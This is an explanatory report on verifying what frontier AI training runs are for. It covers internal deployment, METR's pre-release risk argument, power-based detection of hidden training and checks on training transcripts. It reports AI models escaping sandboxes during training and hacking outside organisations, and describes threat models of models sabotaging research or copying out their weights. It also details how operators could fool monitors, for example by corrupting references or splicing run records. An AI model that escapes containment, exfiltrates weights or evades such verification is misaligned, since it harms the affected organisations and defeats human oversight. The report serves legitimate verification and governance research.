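# How outsiders can tell what a large AI training run is for: safety testing, capability research or deployment

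## What a large training run can be for

A training run is one continuous use of many computer chips to set or change the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Few companies can spend that much, and those that can have begun to explain publicly how they use their chips. A developer may say that a run is meant to test for dangers, or that it will not use a new model for research for some weeks. It may also say that it has delayed a run to work on safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said this in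 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Secrecy makes it hard for people outside the company to check whether a statement of this kind is true. Even without secrecy, someone who watched every operation might be unable to say what the run was for, because the same chips, the same model and often the same computation can serve safety, research and sale together.

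### The stages of a model's life

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because Anthropic described its history in some detail in a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it trained and tested a model. Anthropic trained the model on text from the public web, public and private datasets, and synthetic data produced by other models.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no particular training in doing what a user asks. Engineers measure the size of a pretraining run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each completes per second and the seconds it spends working. This total doesn't indicate what a run is for, since the same amount of computation could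 produce either a commercial product or a research model that nobody outside the company hears about.

Post-training is the later training that shapes what a pretrained model does. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and the weights shift so that similar attempts become more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

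Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Most people encounter it when they ask a chatbot a question, but it also happens during training, since in RL the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. The outputs can also become training data, as in distillation, where developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A data center that runs only inference may therefore be serving customers, running tests or producing training data for the next model.

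Developers evaluate a model throughout its development, usually alternating between post-training and tests until the results satisfy them. Anthropic saved copies of Mythos Preview's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, at various points and evaluated several of them. It also used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards in some of its tests for catastrophic risk. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons development, manipulation and loss of control.

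On February 24, 2026, Anthropic opened an early version of the model to its own staff. This was internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for real work, either before a release or instead of one. Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and published the system card without putting the model on general sale.

### Three purposes and one checkpoint

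Developers have three main purposes in these stages. Safety testing means finding out what harm a model could do, or whether its safeguards hold, by running or training it. Capability research means trying to make present or future models more capable. Deployment preparation means getting a model ready for use by customers or inside the company.

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint on a Monday, partway through post-training. The safety team briefly trains a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, then has it find and exploit software flaws to learn what a thief or a malicious customer could do with it. On Wednesday the research team uses this helpful-only copy to write code for experiments on the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use helpful-only versions for research and development, where an unrestricted model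 is more useful to them. Meanwhile, the product team runs the original checkpoint through thousands of typical customer tasks and uses the scores to plan the last round of RL. All of this happens within a week, on one set of weights and its near-copy, and perhaps on the same chips.

Test results can also have more than one use. A list of the attacks at which the model succeeded is a safety finding, but it also shows the research team which skills the latest round of training improved. For example, Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview showed that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because of that result, Anthropic chose to give the model to a few partners for cyber defence. According to the company, the capabilities that make the model valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks if many people had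 them.

Some work has one main purpose. For example, checking whether a content filter blocks a known list of harmful requests is almost entirely safety testing. Purposes are hardest to separate in the largest runs, because a frontier pretraining run produces the base model that all later work starts from.

### Activity, intent and what the run makes possible

The question of what a training run is for covers what the developer is doing, what it intends, and what the run will let it do afterwards. A true answer to one of these can mislead about the others.

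Activity is what the chips are doing: how many are at work, for how long, on which model and data, and whether they are training the model or only running it. Outsiders have the best chance of verifying this. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists properties that a third party could verify now or in the near future, including the amount of computing power and its division between training and inference, the location of the chips, the origin of the training data, and compliance with safety evaluation protocols. Even the last of these is a fact about activity, since proof that a developer ran a required test would not show what else the developer did with the same weights that week.

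Intent is what the developer means to do with the result. It is recorded in plans, budgets and approvals, most of which are internal to the company. A company also doesn't have a single intention. The engineers who run a test may care only about the danger, while the executives who pay for the chips may expect a product, so the two groups can give different but honest descriptions of the same run. Intentions can also change, as when a developer trains a model purely for study but finds it so useful that staff ask to keep it.

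The resulting option is what someone can do once the run is over, whatever the run was intended for. In the example above, the safety team had a good reason to make a copy without safeguards. But the copy still exists on Friday, and the developer, a careless employee or a thief could use it for something else.

The claim determines whether the activity, the intent or the possible uses of the finished model matter. "We have stopped the run" is about activity, and measurements might confirm it. "We are training this model only to test it" is about intent. "This model could not speed up our research" is about what the finished model could be used for, and only tests of its abilities would show whether that is true. A purpose-blind rule, which limits an activity whatever the reason for it, needs no evidence of intent, whereas an exemption for research leaves room for argument about what counts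 as research. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, and Kwon and Casper list unclear boundaries between exempt research and everyday internal use among the gaps in current AI law.

### How training and deployment came to overlap

Descriptions of AI development long treated training and deployment as separate phases. In this account, the model's weights changed only during training, when it worked in a closed environment and its mistakes did little harm. Once it was deployed, its mistakes affected real people. Kwon and Casper argue that lawmakers adopted a similar view from product regulation, in which development ends before use begins, the risks come from use outside the company, and duties start when the product enters the market.

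With reinforcement learning (RL), developers now train and test models as agents that plan and use tools such as a web browser or a command line, so a model can act on the world while its weights are still changing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses.

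Models under evaluation have gone further and broken into real systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the known cases of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and concluded that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Google and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models during cybersecurity tests. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test, so some of these intrusions may have resulted more from poor isolation than from the models themselves. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced where it had come from, so the victim could observe the activity but needed the developer to explain it.

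OpenAI has since changed how it describes its own process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run, which treats the run itself as a source of risk long before a release. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. The research stage covers training, testing and using models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The stages sort models by how far they can reach rather than by purpose, so "research" could include all three of the purposes above.

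Internal use also blurs the line between deployment and capability research. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, and they separate it from development, in which a tool exists but does not yet do operational work. In practice the two can overlap. A company can keep fine-tuning an internal system week after week, since no customer depends on a stable version, and can let it change experimental code or even launch training runs. At an AI company, the model's everyday work may be designing its successor. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Staff who use a model in this way are deploying it and doing capability research at the same time.

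*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, predicted that the most advanced future systems would be used first inside the companies that build them. Mythos Preview fits the prediction. Early signs of the model's strength worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before opening it to staff. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the system card, the reviewers ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours were found only later, in monitored internal use, so if the summary is right, employees' ordinary work revealed more about the model's safety than the review did.

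### METR's argument of January 2025

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do, had made the general case more than a year earlier. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticizes the practice of testing a model just before its release and treating it as safe until then. This approach works for car crash tests and clinical trials because cars and medicines mainly endanger the people who use them. METR argues that a powerful model is different because merely possessing it or using it in-house can endanger people who never use it.

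The argument rests on three ways a model can lead to harm before release. Someone may steal the weights. Employees may misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. The model itself, acting as an agent, may pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and it may do so even during training. A test just before release comes too late for any of these. METR adds that withdrawing a model from the public ends the risk from malicious customers, and halting internal use ends the risk from that use, but halting a training run leaves weights that can still be stolen.

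METR wants companies to keep testing models before release, which it regards as probably necessary but certainly not sufficient. It also asks them to forecast a model's capabilities before training starts, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It wants better security and monitoring inside the company, and public disclosure with protection for whistleblowers. It concedes that disclosure weakens the protection against theft that secrecy about a model provides.

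When METR published this, the argument was largely about what could happen. The intrusions of 2026 support its claim that models can do damage outside the company during training and testing, but they are not examples of theft or misuse by employees, so the case for those risks still rests on reasoning. Some developers have since moved towards METR's position. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before broad internal use, though it examined alignment, whereas METR had asked for tests of dangerous capabilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would require companies to assess risks before training or internal deployment begins, and would let regulators block either.

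Outsiders therefore can't conclude that a model is safe just because its developer says "we have no plans to release it." That statement is only about what the developer intends, while METR is concerned with what the developer could do with the model once it exists.

### Who is asking, and what a mistake costs them

Several kinds of observers have reason to doubt or believe a developer's account of what a training run is for, and they differ in what they can see and what they stand to lose.

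| Observer | What it can see | Cost of believing a false claim | Cost of doubting a true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Reports that the law requires; whatever becomes public about released products | A dangerous model escapes examination | They obstruct useful safety work |
| Evaluators | Internal data, models and staff, as far as the developer admits them | Their reputation props up the claim | They accuse wrongly and may lose access |
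| Rival companies | Products, publications, hiring, some chip purchases | They slow down alone | They race against a company that has slowed down |
| Rival states | Data centres from the outside, trade in chips, intelligence | They discover a strategic lead late | They escalate over a harmless run |
| Investors | Accounts, announcements, share prices | They misjudge future products and liabilities | They punish prudence |
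| The public | Products, news and what developers publish | People bear a risk they never heard of | Honest warnings lose their force |

Regulators know far more about released products than internal ones. Kwon and Casper point out that a public release brings user reports, independent research, press coverage and competitors' attention, whether or not the developer cooperates, while an internal system brings none of these. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing starts. Evaluators can learn much more about internal systems, but so far mostly by invitation. For example, WPXI reports that Anthropic asked METR to review its internal data and interview its staff.

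Amodei estimates, as WPXI also reports, that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that wrongly believes its competitor has paused could therefore lose a good part of its lead in a single quarter. For states, security is at stake as well as market share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of an AI arms race and sees trusted verification as one way to lower the tension. It also expects resistance, because even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents. The hotline could correct a misreading of an accident, provided that each side believes the other's reports.

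Investors can react to a claim long before anyone checks it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, although Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The rise may reflect what buyers thought of the announcement, but it isn't evidence of what the chips were being used for.

All these observers need diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one purpose than another. A high electricity bill is hardly diagnostic, since testing, research and preparation for release all produce one. Logs of staff using a "test-only" model for their daily coding would be strong evidence against that label.

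## What power and chip measurements can show

Chips draw electric current in patterns that depend on the kind of computation they are running, and a sensor on a power cable can record those patterns without access to the software. Outsiders could compare these measurements with a company's claim that it has stopped a training run. Researchers use the term workload classification for identifying the kind of computation from signals like these. Their studies usually involve an operator, who runs the chips and makes claims about them, and a verifier, who checks those claims from outside.

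### Why training and inference draw power differently

Training repeats the same short cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how a small change to each weight would change the error in those predictions. In the optimizer update, the chips use the results to adjust the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

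The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a physical limit on concealment. An operator can spread the energy use over time or train less, but can't train without doing the extra work. The ratio is of little use by itself to a verifier with only a power meter, who doesn't know how much text the chips have processed. A chip can use the same energy training on one batch as running the model on three. The verifier therefore also needs to look at how the power changes from moment to moment.

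Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update is what most distinguishes training on a single chip. The update involves little arithmetic for each weight, so its speed probably depends on how fast the chip can move weights in and out of memory, and power dips briefly while it happens. Inference also has distinct phases, but it never includes an update. Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, while writing the answer, one word fragment at a time, depends mostly on memory speed.

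A large training run produces a power pattern that a single chip doesn't show. Each chip works on its own share of the batch, and then all of them exchange results before the weights change. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, with high power while the chips compute and lower power while they communicate. According to the published measurements it draws on, computing fills 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so power rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. Customer requests arrive and finish at different times, so the power used to serve them has no shared rhythm.

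Other differences between training and inference are less useful or harder to observe. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judged numerical precision (how many digits the chips keep for each number) to be an unreliable sign, because developers have also trained large models at low precision. They were more hopeful about watching for repeated changes to the weights and thought it might be feasible within three years, but it would require access to the contents of the chips' memory.

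### From a recording to a verdict

A current sensor takes readings, sometimes millions per second. Software cuts the recording into windows, often five seconds long, and reduces each window to a few dozen numbers, such as how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. A statistical model turns these numbers into a score, and the software flags the window if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more hidden training but also flags more innocent work, so the verifier has to decide which mistake is worse. A verifier who watches continuously can also wait for several flagged windows close together before raising an alarm.

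There are two main ways to produce the score. In the usual approach, the verifier records examples of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, labels the recordings, and trains a classifier on them. The classifiers in these studies are mostly random forests, in which hundreds of simple decision trees vote on the label. The verifier then applies the classifier to recordings from the operator's chips. An alarm means the work looks like training, which is usually what the verifier wants to know. However, the classifier has to work on chips it wasn't trained on, and it may fail on kinds of work the verifier didn't think to include.

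In the other approach, the operator first declares what the chips are running. The verifier visits the site, records each declared workload on the operator's own chips, and later flags anything that doesn't match those recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calls this the signature check. It needs no examples of prohibited work, and recordings from one chip don't have to work for another. It is also harder to fool, because hidden work has to closely resemble the declared work rather than just look unlike training. However, an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and the method depends on a complete declaration and honest recordings.

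### What the experiments found

Four studies from 2026 test these ideas on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train most large models. Three use real hardware, either to fit classifiers or to test the signature check, and the fourth uses simulated power data for a whole data centre.

| Study | What it used | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, taken once a second, on nine GPU models | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from all other work |
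| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one Nvidia H200, sampled 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work, on models the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | 200 simulated five-minute recordings of each kind at each setting | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with a 1% false-alarm rate |
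| Kimpson | Current into one Nvidia H200 | 23.4 hours of recordings, with one model of 168 million parameters | At least 99.9% of windows with hidden training flagged |

Rahman and Tajdari relied on telemetry, the readings a chip already reports about itself, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Collecting them doesn't slow the chip down. Their classifier was at least 99% accurate even on a type of GPU left out of its examples, as long as the examples covered the other eight types. A classifier fitted only to one consumer graphics card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. In tests on machines with up to eight GPUs, training across several was harder to hide than training on one, because the traffic between the chips provided extra clues.

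The 98.2% figure should be read with care because more than half of the runs in the sample were training runs. With that mix, nearly all of the classifier's flags were correct, even though it labelled about 3% of the other work as training. A data centre whose operator was keeping its promises would do very little training. If one window in a hundred contained training and the error rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of the flagged windows would actually contain training. Inspectors would spend most of their time on false alarms unless they had other evidence to narrow the search.

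A more basic weakness of telemetry is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so an operator could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if special hardware protects the readings, the channel that carries them and the monitoring software. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping their own sensor around the cables that supply the GPU. The verifier owns this sensor, but somebody has to install it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need to keep monitoring on site.

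The recordings were also tidier than those from a real data centre would be. Each one contained a single workload running in a loop, and every training recording included at least one complete weight update. The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, and all the measurements came from one GPU. The classifier performed almost as well with only one reading in 256, so a real system might not need such fast equipment.

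Kimpson later tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200 running a much smaller model. At its default setting, one flagged every window of prompt reading as training, while the other flagged only 2.4%. Both had performed well on their original data, and a verifier couldn't have predicted the difference from the classifiers themselves. This is a problem for the whole approach because a verifier would always be applying its classifier to someone else's workloads.

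#### The whole data centre

A sensor on every chip would be expensive and intrusive, so Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter at the building's power supply would be enough. Because companies keep such measurements private, the researchers had no recordings from a real facility and simulated the power data instead. They simulated training with an existing model whose settings come from published measurements. They built the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. The only hardware they used was a single Nvidia A100, mainly to measure how much speed and learning an operator would lose by trying to hide a run.

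The detector looks for the once-a-second cycle of synchronised training. The cycle's frequency drifts as chips heat up, networks slow down and faulty parts delay the others. To track it, the detector splits the recording into 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the highest-scoring path through the frames, adding points for frequencies that stand out and subtracting points for jumps between frequencies. A real training cycle produces a high-scoring path whose frequency changes slowly. Ordinary inference usually doesn't, because its power variation has no steady rhythm. The method came from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

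In the simulation, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training using a meter that took only two readings a second. The false-alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute window, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a facility with no large training run. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from many windows before making an accusation. It is unknown whether any of these rates would hold in a real building, particularly since equipment between the chips and the meter can smooth the power supply. Some operators may install such equipment to help the electricity grid, without meaning to hide anything.

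In the classifier studies and the data-centre simulation, accuracy fell for some workloads that an operator had disguised, but the disguises generally made training slower or less efficient.

#### The signature check

Kimpson ran the first published test of a signature check that uses a sensor outside the chip. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of this work alone and set the threshold with separate recordings of text generation and idling. When Kimpson then tested the detector on training, including training hidden in five different ways, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows.

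In another test, the detector ran continuously through a day of recordings in which Kimpson had hidden 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. It detected all of them, though in 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began. For the rest, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

The detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare for an honest operator, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for less than half an hour. The detector raised no alarms in that time, but a sample that short is statistically compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading. The detector's scores also overlapped slightly, with declared windows scoring from 0.39 to 0.68 and training and undeclared non-AI work scoring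 from 0.66 to 0.71.

The method's most serious weakness is the reference, the set of recordings that defines permitted work. It has two parts, one that shows the detector what declared work looks like and one that sets the alarm threshold. If the verifier leaves a declared workload out of both parts, the mistake is easy to notice. When Kimpson omitted idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. Other mistakes give no warning. When idling was missing from the first part but present in the second, it looked so unusual to the detector that the threshold rose too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

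An honest verifier could make that mistake, but an operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose by training a model while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recording. They should also spread it over several days, because a monitor based on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Finally, the verifier should occasionally test the monitor on known training work. Even one such test would have exposed the silent monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. However, some monitors with corrupted references pass when the test uses training that is easy to recognise.

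These results come from one GPU and one small model, whereas a frontier run uses thousands of GPUs and a company may serve many models at once. The operator in the experiment also never adapted to the detector, but a real one might study it and change methods. The signature check's 99.9% figure was therefore measured under good conditions and doesn't predict how the check would perform against a determined government or company.

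### The same signal for different purposes

The idea of classifying workloads is older than these experiments. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that companies renting out computing power should help governments oversee AI. They argued that these companies could probably use billing records and basic technical data to work out whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much computing power it used. Some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do, so the record keeper might not be independent. More importantly, Heim and colleagues said that a provider couldn't determine what data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular evaluation, without access to the customer's code and data.

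Sensors and classifiers have improved since then, but they still separate kinds of computation rather than the reasons for it.

#### Safety fine-tuning and product fine-tuning

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 50,000 examples of refusing to help with weapons. The next week, it fine-tunes the same model on 50,000 examples of polite answers to questions about bank accounts. If the examples are of similar length and the settings are the same, the chips do the same forward passes, backward passes and updates in both weeks. The purpose lies in the text of the examples and in what the developer does with the finished model, and a power recording would show neither. It also wouldn't distinguish either run from one that produces a helpful-only copy for testing.

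Gargiulo and Kulp used fine-tuning of existing models for all their training examples, and their classifier had a single label, "training", for all of it. That label would have been correct whether a safety team or a product team had done the fine-tuning. Even with a perfect record of the examples, safety and product purposes could overlap. Refusal training is part of preparing a model for customers, since a company can't easily sell one that gives dangerous advice.

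Rahman and Tajdari regard it as an advantage that their readings reveal nothing about the weights, data or code, because this should make companies more willing to accept monitoring. But the information left out for privacy would also help a verifier judge the purpose of a training run.

More intrusive measurements can recover some of that information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to reconstruct a model's design and weights, and even the text that users had typed. But a verifier who did this would be taking secrets that the operator wants to protect, so few operators would agree to it. The verifier would also still have to infer the run's purpose from the content.

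#### An evaluation and a customer service

Evaluating a model and running it as a chatbot both use inference. The chips process prompts and generate text whether the model is answering a thousand test questions about dangerous chemistry or a thousand questions from students.

Evaluation and deployment may differ in timing. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that customer requests arrive at times the provider doesn't control, often in bursts, and that the provider generally can't know the future load exactly. An evaluation team can start all its questions at once, so a verifier might be able to tell scheduled work from work that responds to customer requests. But developers also schedule inference for other reasons, such as producing synthetic data to train the next model or processing documents in bulk for a paying customer. And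 an evaluation in which the model works as an agent for hours could look much like a customer using the same agent.

Timing can also mislead the verifier about the kind of computation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a bulk evaluation may repeat its forward passes in step across many chips and produce a cycle similar to that of training. Their detector responds to any regular schedule, so it could flag a company that had promised to replace training with safety tests and was doing so.

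A signature check has a different problem, because it probably can't distinguish evaluations from serving customers with the same model. If the operator declares evaluations and the verifier records some as a reference, the recording will show the model reading prompts and generating text, which it also does when serving customers. The monitor could therefore raise no alarm even if the operator had run no safety tests.

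#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, when the model attempts tasks, and training, when the chips update its weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL post-training, reports that inference takes up most of the elapsed time. A verifier who sampled a few seconds of a training run at random would therefore often record inference. If the developer used separate chips for the two phases, some chips might show only inference.

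Over a longer period, RL differs from serving customers because it repeatedly updates the model, which typically stays the same over many customer requests (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). A verifier might detect these updates, particularly by comparing many chips over several hours. But none of the four experiments describes an RL run among its ordinary training workloads, so their accuracy figures don't show how often a verifier would succeed.

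Detecting this cycle would identify the process as RL but not show its purpose. Developers can use the same cycle to train a model to write better software, refuse harmful requests or sound friendly to customers. It can also look very much like an evaluation, since many evaluations also score a model's attempts at a set of tasks. The only difference may be whether the developer keeps the resulting changes to the weights. Kimpson's signature check raised alarms throughout a test run that calculated updates and discarded them all, just as it did for training that kept them. An outsider therefore couldn't conclude from an alarm that a model had changed, or for what purpose.

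Power measurements are therefore most useful for checking claims that don't depend on a run's purpose, such as a claim that certain chips have stopped training. Even then, a verifier would also need to know about the company's other chips. That requires compute accounting, which compares a site's total capacity with its declared work. Power measurements could also help enforce a rule that applies regardless of purpose, but an exemption for safety training would require other evidence.

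### Whether the boundary will last

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, Ansari argued that even the distinction between training and inference might stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. One technical reason is that workload classification works only while the two leave different signatures, and the difference could shrink as their designs converge.

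Regulators have concentrated on training because they assumed that dangerous abilities arise there. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways in which capability now grows after training. A model can solve harder problems if it makes many attempts or reasons for longer. It can do more when developers connect it to tools and a lasting memory. Developers can also compress an able model to run on consumer hardware, where no data-centre meter would record it. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model did enough extra computation during use.

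If this is right, a developer could honestly report that it had trained nothing for three months, and the monitors would confirm it, even though its systems had become considerably more capable. Staff could also spend those months using the existing model to design the next one, and all of that work would count as inference.

Developers already improve results by using more computation after training, so the boundary between training and inference matters less than it did, whether or not anyone can still detect it. The prediction that their signals will merge is more speculative. In experiments published after Ansari's April survey, researchers could usually tell ordinary training from ordinary inference, and the backward pass will keep using extra energy as long as developers train models as they do now. The signals are most likely to become hard to separate in RL, because it already consists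 mostly of inference, and the experiments have provided the least information about RL.

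## Checking what an operator says its chips did

Power measurements don't reveal the training data, but the operator can provide it. In a declaration, the operator states what its chips ran and supplies code, data and checkpoints as evidence. The verifier then has to check whether the declared work happened and whether the chips also did any undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems because an operator could describe a workload falsely, or describe some workloads honestly and leave out another.

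Suppose a company with 10,000 chips says it spent a month training a model to refuse dangerous requests and then tested how well the model could hack.

### Registering the run and repeating parts of it

The company first registers a training transcript, which contains the training code, the examples in the order they were used, the settings, the random seeds (the numbers that determine every "random" choice in the run) and the checkpoints. Anyone with the full transcript and enough chips could repeat the run. At first the company gives the verifier only a hash of each file, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing the file changes the hash, so the company can't rewrite its records after it learns which parts the verifier wants to see.

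*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed tying these transcripts to the chips. At random moments, built-in software would copy the part of the model held in a chip's memory and store a hash of it. An inspector who later picked that chip could ask the company for a transcript that would have produced those weights. A company that had hidden the run would have no honest transcript to provide.

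The inspector wouldn't need to visit every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Shavit considered an owner with 100,000 chips, each of which saves a snapshot about once every ten days. If the rules set a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. If the limit were instead the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the inspector would need to check about 24,300 chips a year.

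The verifier must also check that the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. It loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair on chips that both sides trust, trains on the examples the company declared for that segment, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Shavit took this step from proof-of-learning, a method researchers devised for disputes over who owns a model.

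Random sampling is good at catching large lies. If the company invented a tenth of its segments, 22 random picks would hit at least one of them about 90% of the time. But the company could instead join the records of two real runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and in a record of 1,000 segments, 22 random picks would find it about 2% of the time.

The verifier therefore needs a test that takes little enough computation to apply to every segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, base one on the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on. They take the model's average error on text it never saw and subtract its error on a declared example. The difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that example, then slowly shrinks. If the company made up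 a checkpoint, the jump will usually be missing. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of open models, where it was clearer at a billion parameters than at 70 million. Choi and colleagues report that their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

The verifier can also use the jump to put an upper limit on how much declared data the company could have skipped. It measures the jump for a sample of text the model never saw and finds the cutoff for the lowest tenth of scores. About a tenth of any skipped examples should also fall below that cutoff, while examples the model trained on seldom do. If 2% of the declared examples fall below it, at most about a fifth of all declared examples (2% divided by 10%) can have been skipped.

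These tests are much worse at catching small lies. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses far less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a declaration that is wrong about only a few examples.

### Why honest runs don't match exactly

The verifier can't rely on comparing the hash of its own result with the company's, because two correct runs of the same training rarely end in exactly the same weights. Chips round numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations matters. With three digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors that may finish in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they slowly grow because each update builds on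 the previous one. Using a different model of chip adds further differences.

The verifier has to measure how far apart the results are and decide how much difference to accept. Let S be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, C the checkpoint the company claims to have reached, and R the one the verifier reaches. Choi and colleagues use

error = |R − C| ÷ ½(|R − S| + |C − S|)

where the bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The lower half of the formula is the average distance travelled during the segment. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.3 units apart, the error is 0.03. If the company had invented C by moving 10 units in an unrelated direction, R and C would be about 14 units apart and the error would be about 1.4.

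Real cheating would probably fall between these extremes, so the verifier must trade off false alarms against missed cheating, as with a power classifier. Baker and colleagues find the existing training experiments encouraging because the hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating. However, the models tested were also small.

Inference is easier to repeat exactly than training. Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation and a remedy for each. For example, the operator can record its random seeds, keep the same requests together in each batch, and use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference. Training can also be repeated exactly, at least on some hardware. Google used fully deterministic infrastructure to train its first Gemini models.

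### Faithfulness and uniqueness

A declaration is faithful if running the declared code on the declared data produces the claimed results. Re-running segments of the training tests this. But a faithful declaration can still be false, because the company might find a second training history that leads to the same model. So the declaration also has to be unique, meaning that the company couldn't in practice have produced it without doing the declared work.

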